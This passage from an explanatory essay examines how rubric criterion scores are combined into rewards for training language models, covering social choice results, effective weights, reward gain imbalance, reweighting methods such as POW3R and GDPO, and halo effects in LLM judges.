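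We could keep majority voting and accept, as a few philosophers do, that "better" sometimes forms cycles. Cycles needn't prevent someone from choosing one option. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a candidate that beats all the others, and otherwise taking the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. That gave a winner or a shortlist on 79 of the 80 OpenML datasets. This approach doesn't help with GRPO, which requires a number for every response, because numbers can't form a cycle.

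Or we could leave some pairs unranked, and call one response better only if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. This never produces a cycle, but it can leave most pairs unranked. If the features ranked responses independently and without ties, this rule would rank only a quarter of pairs with three features, and one pair in 512 with ten.

For each of these two rules, a theorem shows that it is the only one that satisfies certain further conditions. Both theorems assume that the features are interchangeable. Treating voters as interchangeable is fair to them, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that we don't owe features fairness, and some may matter more than others.

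### What Pareto settles

Even people who want to rank more cases than this allows usually accept the rankings it gives. Hedden and Muñoz (2024), in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle behind them, *Strong Pareto*: one thing is better overall than another if it is better on at least one dimension and at least as good on every other.

In the ibuprofen example, the two responses were equally safe, but A was more accurate and B had better tone, so strong Pareto doesn't rank them. If a rewrite raised A's tone to match B's, A would win under any positive weights, so nobody would have to choose the weights. The principle can therefore rank two responses only when there is no trade-off between them.

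The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that Strong Pareto fails even for pairs with no trade-off. If two lives are alike except that one has much more pleasure, the extra pleasure might leave that life unbalanced and worse overall. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it is another dimension. Suppose the first life scores 50 for both pleasure and meaning, and the second scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. They propose measuring balance as −2 times the gap between the two scores, which gives 0 for the first life and −100 for the second. The second life is now worse in one respect, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better overall. And if imbalance doesn't make a life worse in any respect, they see no reason to think it makes the life worse overall.

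Replacing "confident" with "appropriately confident" defended the sum in the same way. The worry is that a defender who can always add another dimension will never have to accept a counterexample. I think that makes Strong Pareto more useful as a check on a list of features than as a discovery about value. If raising one feature can make a response worse while everything else on the list stays the same, the list has the wrong features or is missing one.

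Hedden and Muñoz also suggest a working hypothesis called *Dimensionalism*, which says that how two things compare overall depends only on how they compare along the dimensions. One objection is that the weights might depend on the subject. Simplicity, for example, might count for more in a theory of physics than in a theory of ecology, but being about physics isn't itself a way for a theory to be good. They answer that we should look for deeper dimensions that explain the difference, but admit there is no guarantee of finding any. The same question arises for ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, so two responses to different prompts can have identical feature scores and different overall scores. For responses to the same prompt, the weights are fixed, so Dimensionalism holds.

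### Comparing one feature with another

Strong Pareto leaves most pairs unranked, so a developer who wants a full ranking has to drop Arrow's assumption that only the rankings on each feature count. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this is a natural solution for many words. Which rule the developer can then use depends on what the scores mean.

Temperature in Celsius has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. This is called an *interval scale*. If features have interval scales and one unit on each can be compared with one unit on the others, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's remaining conditions. Length and mass are on *ratio scales*, which have a true zero, so that "twice as long" makes sense. If every feature has a ratio scale and no mark is negative, a weighted product is available:

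$$\prod_i v_i^{\,c_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the mark on feature $i$ and the exponent $c_i$ acts as its weight. No common unit is necessary. With some further conditions, including that small changes in the marks can't overturn a clear preference, the weighted product is the only possible rule.

We can see the difference by changing the scale for tone. Responses A and B still have accuracy marks of 0.9 and 0.5. The sum uses weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, and the product multiplies the two marks. Safety is equal, so we leave it out of the table.

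| Scale for tone | Tone marks (A, B) | Weighted sum (A, B) | Product (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.4, 1.0 | **0.53**, 0.45 | 0.36, **0.50** |
| 0 to 5 | 2, 5 | 0.85, **1.25** | 1.8, **2.5** |
| 1 to 2 | 1.4, 2.0 | **0.73**, 0.65 | **1.26**, 1.00 |

Marking tone out of 5 changes the winner only under the sum, and starting the scale at 1 changes it only under the product. So someone who adds must justify the unit, and someone who multiplies must justify the zero. Accuracy might have a natural zero if the mark is the share of claims that are correct, but it is much harder to say what zero tone would be. Multiplying also doesn't work when marks can be negative, as on a scale from −2 to 2.

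Neither formula determines what the weights should be. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that words like "healthier" are vague, because several sets of weights are acceptable and people haven't settled on one. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under all the acceptable sets, and indeterminate if it holds under only some of them. In the ibuprofen example, A is better whenever accuracy weighs more than 1.5 times as much as tone. If the acceptable ratios range from 2 to 4, A is definitely better. If they range from 1 to 3, the comparison is indeterminate, which a single overall score would not show.

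### When the scales are of different kinds

Features may not even have the same kind of scale. A word count has a true zero, while a judge might only be able to say which of two responses has more engaging language. Hedden and Nebel (2024) take up this problem in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. One quick fix is to reduce the word count to a ranking, but this throws away useful information. Another is to invent information about engaging language, for example by giving each response a point for every other response it beats, but this is arbitrary.

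They also discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that looks worse than Arrow's. Suppose the features fall into groups, and nothing in one group is comparable with anything in another. The theorem assumes conditions much like Arrow's and, again, that tiny changes in the marks can't overturn a clear preference. It follows that one group must decide every comparison by itself, and features outside that group can't break ties.

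One response is to say that the features are comparable after all, but Hedden and Nebel doubt this. They think it makes no sense to ask whether someone is more courageous than she is honest. Another response is to rank the features by strict priority, so that lower-priority features only break ties. They consider this too extreme for most concepts, because the slightest loss on a higher-priority feature would outweigh any gain on lower-priority ones.

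Hedden and Nebel's own answer is that the theorem doesn't distinguish a change of unit from a real change in the objects. It requires the ranking to stay the same when all the numbers on a feature double, because doubling might just be a change of unit, such as from inches to half-inches. But the numbers could also double because the objects are twice as long, and that may well affect the ranking. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Changing the unit then leaves the quantities the same, and there is no longer a general reason to require the same ranking after a real change. This allows many rules, including weighted sums.

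The table above shows why this is reasonable. Marking tone out of 5 changed the winner only because the weight stayed at 0.2. That weight was 0.2 for each unit of the old scale, which is 0.04 for each unit of the new one. With this correction, A wins again by 0.53 to 0.45. So a weight has a unit, like a price per kilogram. Such weights are compatible with the theorem, but Hedden and Nebel don't say how to choose them. They expect the reasons for choosing particular weights to differ from one concept to another.

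When several people do the judging, their scores must also be comparable with one another. In *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*, List (2004) studied groups of people who each have several dimensions of welfare. Under conditions like Arrow's, too little comparability between people makes one person a dictator, and too little comparability between dimensions lets one dimension dominate. Reasonable rules exist when there is enough of both kinds of comparability. Similarly, a developer who combines feature scores from several annotators must decide whether one annotator's 4 means the same as another's, as well as how tone compares with accuracy.

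### What this means for rubrics

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out a weighted rubric score, which uses numbers and weights. Using numbers doesn't make the scores comparable, though. Giving accuracy a weight of 0.5 and tone a weight of 0.2 treats one point of accuracy as worth two and a half points of tone, and somebody should be able to defend that ratio.

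Hedden and Nebel's doubts about comparing courage with honesty don't rule out such a defence. The developer only has to say whether a given gain in accuracy would improve the response more than a given gain in tone, not whether the response is more accurate than it is warm. People can answer that by choosing between responses, but their answers justify fixed weights only if the features are preferentially independent.

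A reward for a checkable right answer avoids these problems. Gunjal and colleagues describe it as a rubric with a single criterion, and an exchange rate is needed only when there are two or more criteria.

### Rewards that keep only the ranking

Some training methods avoid absolute scores. In *RRC* (2026), the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a language model acting as judge compares them in pairs. The reward for each response is the number of others it beats. As in pairwise rubric scoring, it doesn't matter how strict the judge is. The judge's verdicts can contradict each other, and the method adjusts for this.

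What the method gives up is the size of the gaps. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. Three are nearly equal and one is terrible. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Here are the GRPO advantages from each:

| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Wins | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 3 | 1.34 |
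| 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The third response is almost as good as the best, but training on the wins makes it less probable, while training on the scores makes it more probable. Losing the gaps between scores matters little if the scores were noise from an unreliable judge, but if they were accurate, the policy learns to avoid a good response. The gap between two win-based rewards also depends on how many other responses fall between them.

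Counting wins also requires comparing features. When one response is more accurate and the other is warmer, the judge has to decide for itself how much weight to give each quality in order to pick a winner, as in implicit aggregation.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) makes one of these choices explicit. Its reward model reads a group of responses and ranks them. In its training data, every response with a verified correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and scores from an ordinary reward model mostly determine the order among equally correct responses. This makes correctness a dictator in Arrow's sense, which seems right for a mathematics problem because no amount of clarity makes up for a wrong answer. It would be harder to defend for a letter of condolence, where a cold tone matters more than a small error in a date.

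## Does a criterion's weight say how much it counts?

A criterion's *effective weight* is its influence on how the responses rank. It can be very different from the assigned weight because it also depends on the scores that the weights multiply. For example, if a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 8 and tone a weight of 2, accuracy may not have four times as much influence as tone.

### How the two come apart

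A judge may separate good responses from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 1 by how sure it is that a response meets it. The judge can easily check whether a reply about ibuprofen gives the maximum daily dose, but it is less sure whether the reply acknowledges the man's worry, so its marks for acknowledgement stay near the middle. The three criteria in this invented example have equal weights.

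| Criterion | Mark if met | Mark if not met | Dose reply | Gentle reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Acknowledges his worry | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Explains the risk in plain words | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The gentle reply meets two criteria and the dose reply meets one, but the dose reply scores higher because meeting the dose criterion adds 0.9 to the total, while meeting either of the others adds 0.2.

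A criterion has no effect on the ranking if every response in the group meets it or every response fails it. Suppose "advises him to ask a pharmacist" has a weight of 10 and two minor criteria have weights of 3 and 2. If all sixteen responses in a GRPO group give this advice, they all get the same 10 points, and the minor criteria decide the order even though they carry only a third of the total weight. On a benchmark the 10 points still count, because the absolute score matters there.

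Two criteria can also restate one requirement, so that it counts twice. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 4 for advising the man to ask a pharmacist, and 4 for recommending professional advice before he takes it. The rubric's author thinks the warning matters more than the advice, but a response with only the advice gets 8 points and one with only the warning gets 6. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes this problem, and adds that several minor criteria with equal weights can outweigh an essential one even if they don't overlap. Overlap may also be hard to spot from the wording. For example, ArmoRM's designers had to subtract verbosity from its other scores.

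One formula covers all of these cases. If the overall score is $R=\sum_k w_k s_k$, its variance across the responses is

$$\text{Var}(R)=\sum_k w_k\,\text{Cov}(s_k,R)$$

so criterion $k$ accounts for a share $w_k\,\text{Cov}(s_k,R)/\text{Var}(R)$ of the spread. Sharper marks increase this share, and a criterion on which every response gets the same mark has a share of zero. For duplicates, take three yes/no criteria with equal weights, each met by half the responses. If two of them always agree and the third is independent, the pair accounts for 80% of the spread and the third criterion for 20%, although its stated share is a third.

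The formula can't show whether the overlap is a mistake, because two criteria may go together simply because better responses meet both.

### Reward gain

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied what happens when a judge is sharper on some criteria than on others. Their judge is a language model that answers Yes or No to whether a response meets a criterion. Its score $D_k$ is the logarithm of the probability of Yes minus the logarithm of the probability of No, so a positive score means that Yes is more likely. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the response truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The *reward gain* of the criterion is the gap between the average scores in the two cases:

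$$\Delta_k=\text{mean}(D_k\text{ if met})-\text{mean}(D_k\text{ if not met})$$

A criterion with weight $w_k$ and gain $\Delta_k$ affects the expected reward through $w_k\Delta_k$, so equal weights don't give equal influence when the gains differ. In the table above, the gains are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged responses from the labelled dataset PointRubric, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

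Any score can be written as $D_k=a_k+\Delta_kY_k+\varepsilon_k$, where $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion and $\varepsilon_k$ is whatever is left over. Suppose response $i$ meets $S_i$ of the $K$ criteria and response $j$ meets $S_j$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average gain. With equal weights, the difference between their rewards splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

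The base signal is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. The gain imbalance is positive when the gains of the criteria that only $i$ meets add up to more than they would if each were average. For the gentle reply against the dose reply, the base signal is +0.14, the imbalance is −0.31 and the residual is 0. The total is −0.17, so the gentle reply ranks second even though it meets more criteria.

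Fan and colleagues tried to remedy this by rescaling each criterion's scores so that the average was 0 for responses that fail it and 1 for those that meet it. With Mistral-7B, this lowered the share of PointRubric groups in fully correct order from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though the rescaling used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

Rescaling removes the imbalance but magnifies the residual error in the judge's marks. Suppose the mark for acknowledging the man's worry varies by 0.1 for no good reason. Dividing by the gain of 0.2 turns this into 0.5, half the value of meeting a criterion. The same error on the dose criterion becomes only 0.11. Without rescaling, the uneven gains limit the influence of criteria that the judge marks vaguely.

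Part of the fall may come from how the researchers did the rescaling. They estimated the gains separately within each group, and if all the responses in a group had the same true label on a criterion, they left that criterion's scores unscaled. This happened for at least one criterion in 114 of the 417 groups. The unscaled scores could vary by several points through noise alone, while a rescaled criterion had a gain of only 1. This mismatch is much smaller for probabilities of Yes, which stay between 0 and 1, but rescaling them still lowered the share of correct groups from 74.58% to 71.70%.

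But the imbalance does cause errors. Mistral-7B's raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the response that met more criteria, and 86.44% when it favoured the other response. For Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer judge, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues limit how much any one criterion can contribute, instead of equalising the gains. Their method, *Dual-Center Clipping*, pools the scores of all the responses in a group on all the criteria and sorts them. It tries every way of splitting the sorted list into a low and a high cluster, and keeps the split whose scores lie closest to their clusters' medians. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and reduces any score above the upper median to that one. The reward is the average of the resulting scores.

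Suppose one response meets the first two of three criteria and scores 3, 5 and −20, while a worse response meets only the third and scores −8, −6 and 18. The raw totals are −12 and 4, so the worse response wins. The median score is −8 for unmet criteria and 5 for met ones. Clipping the scores to this range changes the −20 to −8 and the 18 to 5. The totals become 0 and −9, so the better response wins.

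The table shows the percentage of groups in fully correct order. RubricHub-6 has six responses to each prompt and sixteen criteria, and its labels come from a model-based review.

| Scores averaged | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
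| Probability of Yes | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| Clipped | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Clipping did best in every column, but replacing the judge made a much bigger difference. Yes/no verdicts did badly largely because they produce many ties, and a tie between unequal responses counts as an error. Clipping only from above gave the correct order in 1,004 of the 1,964 groups, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends, so the lower limit added almost nothing.

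The researchers then used the scores to train Mistral-7B with GRPO, and Qwen3.6-27B served as the judge. On WritingBench, a writing test with its own criteria and scoring model, the untrained policy scored 43.32. Training raised its score to 45.83 with raw scores, 48.53 with probabilities and 52.24 with clipping, averaged over three runs each. Only the treatment of the scores differed between these runs, which is good evidence that clipping helped, at least for this policy and judge.

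In the ranking tests, the "true" order ranks responses by how many criteria they meet. The percentages therefore measure how closely the reward follows the rubric, and they would be just as high for a rubric full of trivial criteria. WritingBench is a more independent test of quality.

PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. In a further experiment, the researchers used these weights to define the true order on a separate test set. For each of the two judges, they combined the scores in five ways and compared official with equal weights, which gave ten cases. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four cases and no better in two, even though they defined the true order. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine cases.

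### Reweighting during training

A policy's responses change as it learns, so a criterion's effective weight changes too. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight goes to criteria that can't affect the ranking because all the responses in a group meet them or all fail them. They sampled groups of responses from two models before any training on the rubrics. In these groups, 17–26% of the criteria were met by every response, and another 20–33% were met by none. Together, these criteria held 45–51% of the weight within each category, such as truthfulness or style.

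Their method, POW3R, shifts weight towards criteria on which the responses differ. It multiplies each weight $w_j$ by a factor

$$\alpha_j=\text{clip}\Bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\;0.67,\;1.5\Bigr)$$

where $g_j$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on criterion $j$ and $\bar g$ is the weighted average of these in its category. The clip keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5, and the factor moves only a fifth of the way to its new value after each pass through the prompts. Every category keeps an equal share of the reward.

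In a rubric with one category, reducing the weight of a criterion that every response meets only scales up the differences between responses by a common factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Reducing the weight can therefore help only if it changes the balance between categories, or between criteria on which the responses differ.

Tyagi and colleagues trained six policies, three on prompts with images and three on HealthBench, and scored all of them with the original weights. POW3R was best in 24 of 30 comparisons. On HealthBench's hard questions, one small Qwen model scored 29.6% with a plain weighted sum, 30.5% with fixed weights and balanced categories, and 32.7% with POW3R. They also report that POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps, but this compares it with the slower of the two fixed-weight rules at each score. Compared with the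 faster rule, the range is 2 to 3.5 times, measured from checkpoints 83 steps apart. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a smaller benefit of about 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO.

*Focal Reward*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), shifts weight to criteria with room for improvement. For each criterion, it averages the scores of the responses in the group, giving more weight to responses with higher rewards, and divides by the maximum score to get $P_k$. The criterion's new weight is proportional to $w_k(1-P_k)^2$, where $w_k$ is its original weight. If two criteria have equal original weights and $P_k$ is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, the second gets 25 times the weight of the first. Huang and colleagues note that this can change the order of the responses.

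They trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks, including HealthBench and WritingBench. Average scores were 1.38 to 2.50 points higher than with the best fixed weights. They claim a win in all 18 comparisons, but they count only the better of their method's two versions each time. The version that starts from equal weights scored lower than fixed weights on one benchmark for one model.

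Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, changed the order of the calculation. GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total, whereas GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Suppose a group has two responses scored on two equally weighted yes/no rewards, and the worse response earns neither. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the better response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives +1 and −1 if it earns one and +2 and −2 if it earns both, so the policy learns more from the larger difference.

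Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools. Over five runs, its accuracy averaged 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. In mathematics, they rewarded a small DeepSeek model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, the model trained with GDPO had 29.4% accuracy and 6.5% of its responses were over the limit, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for GRPO. GDPO's benefit was shorter responses, with almost no loss of accuracy from the untrained model's 29.8%.

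They also found that changing the stated weights often did little. With a larger DeepSeek model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. Under GRPO, the share of AIME responses that were too long moved by less than half a percentage point. It rose clearly only when the length weight was cut to 0.25. Length was much easier to learn than correctness, so the policy soon met the limit almost every time. Responses then rarely differed on this criterion, so its weight had little effect.

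### Does reweighting change what the policy learns to value?

Suppose 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion with weight 4, and 8 of 16 meet another with weight 3. The table shows how much each criterion counts under each rule, assuming that both criteria belong to the same category, POW3R's factors have settled, and Focal Reward counts all responses equally.

| Rule | Met by 15 of 16 | Met by 8 of 16 | Ratio |
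|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| POW3R | 3.37 | 3.63 | 0.93 |
| Focal Reward | 0.14 | 6.86 | 0.02 |
| GDPO | 16.5 | 6.0 | 2.75 |

Under the stated weights, a response that fails only the first criterion ranks below one that fails only the second. POW3R and Focal Reward reverse this order. GDPO keeps it but more than doubles the ratio of the first weight to the second. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the influence of criteria with a larger one, whereas POW3R gives those criteria more weight. POW3R and GDPO both report improvements over GRPO, but they used different tasks and different kinds of reward, so their results don't show which approach is better for a given rubric.

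All three methods therefore change which responses training favours. Whether this also changes the final policy depends on whether the criteria conflict. A response that meets every criterion gets the highest score under any positive weights, so if the policy can learn to write such responses, reweighting affects only how quickly it learns to meet each criterion. If the criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, the weights determine the compromise, and different weighting rules can lead to different policies. *MetaRubric* (2026), which gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that a policy keeps failing, says that reweighting should change only the emphasis. Testing with the original weights, as Tyagi and colleagues do, is a good check on this, although an average score could still hide a shift from one criterion to another.

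### When equal weights are good enough

Dawes (1979) made a much older case for not worrying about weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict the ratings that staff later gave 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. With weights fitted to half the students, the predictions for other students had a correlation of 0.38 with the staff ratings. With equal weights on the three standardised measures, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19, although just 23 students had usable committee ratings.

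Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the coded features did. This favours combining feature scores with a formula over relying on a judge's overall impression, at least when the judge is human.

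*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* gives a mathematical reason why equal weights do so well. When measures are standardised and uncorrelated, the loss in accuracy is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so small errors reduce accuracy very little. If the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, they explain 52% of the variation in the outcome, while weights of 0.5 each explain 50%.

Dawes's result depends on several conditions. The measures must be standardised, as his were, so that they have equal spread as well as equal weights. Putting equal weights on a judge's raw scores doesn't equalise their spread. Each measure must also have a known direction of effect, whatever the values of the others. Confidence fails this condition because it improves a right answer and makes a wrong one worse. Equal weights have the advantage over fitted ones mainly when there are fewer than about 15 or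 20 observations for each measure, or when nobody can measure the outcome.

Many rubrics meet the last condition, since their authors have no measured outcome to fit weights to. But equal weights are a poor choice when one criterion matters far more than the rest. If the best weights in the example were 0.9 and 0.1, they would explain 82% of the variation, while equal weights would explain only 50%. A rubric that checks whether a response warns about a dangerous drug combination is probably closer to this case.

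## Do judges score each feature separately?

Weighting feature scores is only useful if the scores are right, and a judge's score for accuracy may also reflect other qualities. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on intelligence, physique, leadership and character, the ratings correlated more closely than the qualities themselves plausibly could. He concluded that the officers' general impression of each man influenced every rating, which is known as the halo effect.

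Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can help distinguish a halo effect from a real dependence between features. Suppose someone rewrites the inaccurate reply about ibuprofen in a warmer tone without changing its factual claims. If people now think the reply is worse, the value of tone depends on accuracy, and the developer needs a different aggregation rule. If the judge gives the reply a higher accuracy score, the fault is in the scoring, because the claims haven't changed.

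A halo effect also changes the features' effective weights. With weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.2 on tone, raising the tone score from 0.4 to 1.0 should add 0.12 to the overall score. If the better tone also raises the accuracy score from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall score rises by another 0.05, so tone counts as if its weight were about 0.28. A developer could lower the weight on tone to compensate, but that works only if the halo effect is the same for every response.

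### A false fact that costs marks for grammar

Language models used as judges have made this kind of mistake. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make 18 edited versions of each of 1,000 texts, such as summaries of conversations. Each edit was meant to damage one quality. GPT-3.5 then scored the texts on eleven criteria, one at a time. The table shows how far the average score fell after four of the edits.

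| Edit | Grammar | Fluency | Simplicity | No contradiction of the source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.97 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.09 |
| Added details that the source doesn't mention | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

One edit replaced a summary's claim that other tablet brands were better than Apple with the claim that Apple was the best. The new sentence is grammatical, but edits like this lowered grammar scores almost as much as wrong verb forms did. Added details lowered grammar and fluency scores much less, and barely lowered the overall score. This is what we would expect from a halo effect, where a fault lowers other scores when it worsens the judge's view of the whole text.

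Vague definitions don't explain the result. Hu and colleagues asked 40 people which criteria each edit should affect, and with detailed definitions, their answers matched the design 94.4% of the time. Telling the model to use only the stated criterion brought small, unstable improvements. Scores fell in much the same way even when the criterion was left blank, so the researchers suspect that the model has a default way of judging that instructions hardly change. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage, but the damage also affected its unrelated scores more.

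Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so the numbers are out of date. The design is still worth copying, because it changes one quality and checks whether the scores for the others change too.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Hu and colleagues first became suspicious because GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria were more strongly correlated than people's scores were. That was a good reason to investigate, but correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, since good responses tend to be good in several ways.

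In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove this real overlap from the data. Twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national secondary school exam. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges, and was 0.64 in the human marks. A statistical model then predicted each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. If a judge's marks for grammar and argument on the same essay are both higher than predicted, the judge may be letting one impression affect both.

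These leftover differences had an average correlation of 0.26. The correlation ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Whether that is worse than human marking is less clear. Sunkavalli first compared it with the marks of trained people on two sets of English essays, where the same statistic was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges seemed to have at least as much halo as people. Then the judges scored those English essays too, on the same traits as the people:

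| | Judges, median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Once the statistical model covered people and judges together, the people's halo figures rose and were higher than those of most judges, even though the people's marks hadn't changed. The statistic depends too much on how the model is fitted to be comparable across studies. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and finds no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained people. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the judges were limited to 100 tokens per reply, which left little room to reason before giving marks.

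### Does the overall verdict follow the criterion scores?

Under implicit aggregation, the judge also combines the features itself, so a developer needs to know whether its overall verdict follows from its criterion scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's responses with GPT-4's. The judges gave a preference on five criteria and then an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, each criterion's correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

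The researchers also edited the responses of the top-scoring model. Its overall score fell by 96% when they made the tone sarcastic, but by only 13% when they changed one important fact in each response. They concluded that judges put style above substance.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The sarcastic edit changed the tone of the whole response, while the other edit changed a single fact, so the two may not be equally large failures. The correlations also appear to be between models' total scores rather than individual verdicts. Models with better style may also have been better in other ways, so the 0.999 correlation can't establish that style determined the verdicts.

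A later paper looked at the individual verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, again used Arena-Hard-Auto and the same five criteria. Let $s_1,\dots,s_5$ be the judge's scores on the five criteria in one comparison and $V$ its overall verdict, all on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". They fitted

$$V\approx a+\sum_{j}b_j\,s_j+\sum_{j\le k}c_{jk}\,s_j\,s_k$$

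first without the last sum and then with it. The terms of that sum with $j=k$ are squares of single scores, and the others are products of two scores, which represent interactions between criteria.

| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Gain from squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 4 points | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 4 points | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 2 points | 52% |
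| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 3 points | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 3 points | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 3 points | 87–91% |

When the researchers turned the verdicts into one score per model, a weighted sum of criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation. Averaging over hundreds of questions evidently hides most of what the criteria fail to explain. That may not matter much for ranking models, but it matters more in GRPO, which trains a model on the scores of individual responses.

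### Two readings of a poor fit

One interpretation of the unexplained variation is that the judge ignores its rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) takes this view and treats the variation as bias from outside the stated criteria.

Alternatively, the judge may respond to things the fitted formula leaves out, such as interactions between criteria or qualities that the rubric doesn't list. Feuer and colleagues' results count against simple interactions, because the squares and products added so little. But their instructions told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". If the judge follows this advice, no single set of weights will fit its scores well.

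Suppose half the questions are about code, where the judge considers only correctness, and half ask for letters, where it considers only style. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread, a single weighted sum of them explains only half of the variation in the judge's verdicts, even though the judge bases every verdict on one of the two scores. Adding products of the scores wouldn't improve the fit, because the scores can't be used to tell which kind of question was asked.

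Changing weights can't explain much, however, if the criterion scores are nearly identical. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If individual verdicts were correlated that strongly, a judge could follow one criterion per question, using all five equally often, and a single set of weights would still explain about 94% of the variation. But the correlations may largely reflect which models were compared. They ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that any judge would probably rate worse on nearly every criterion.

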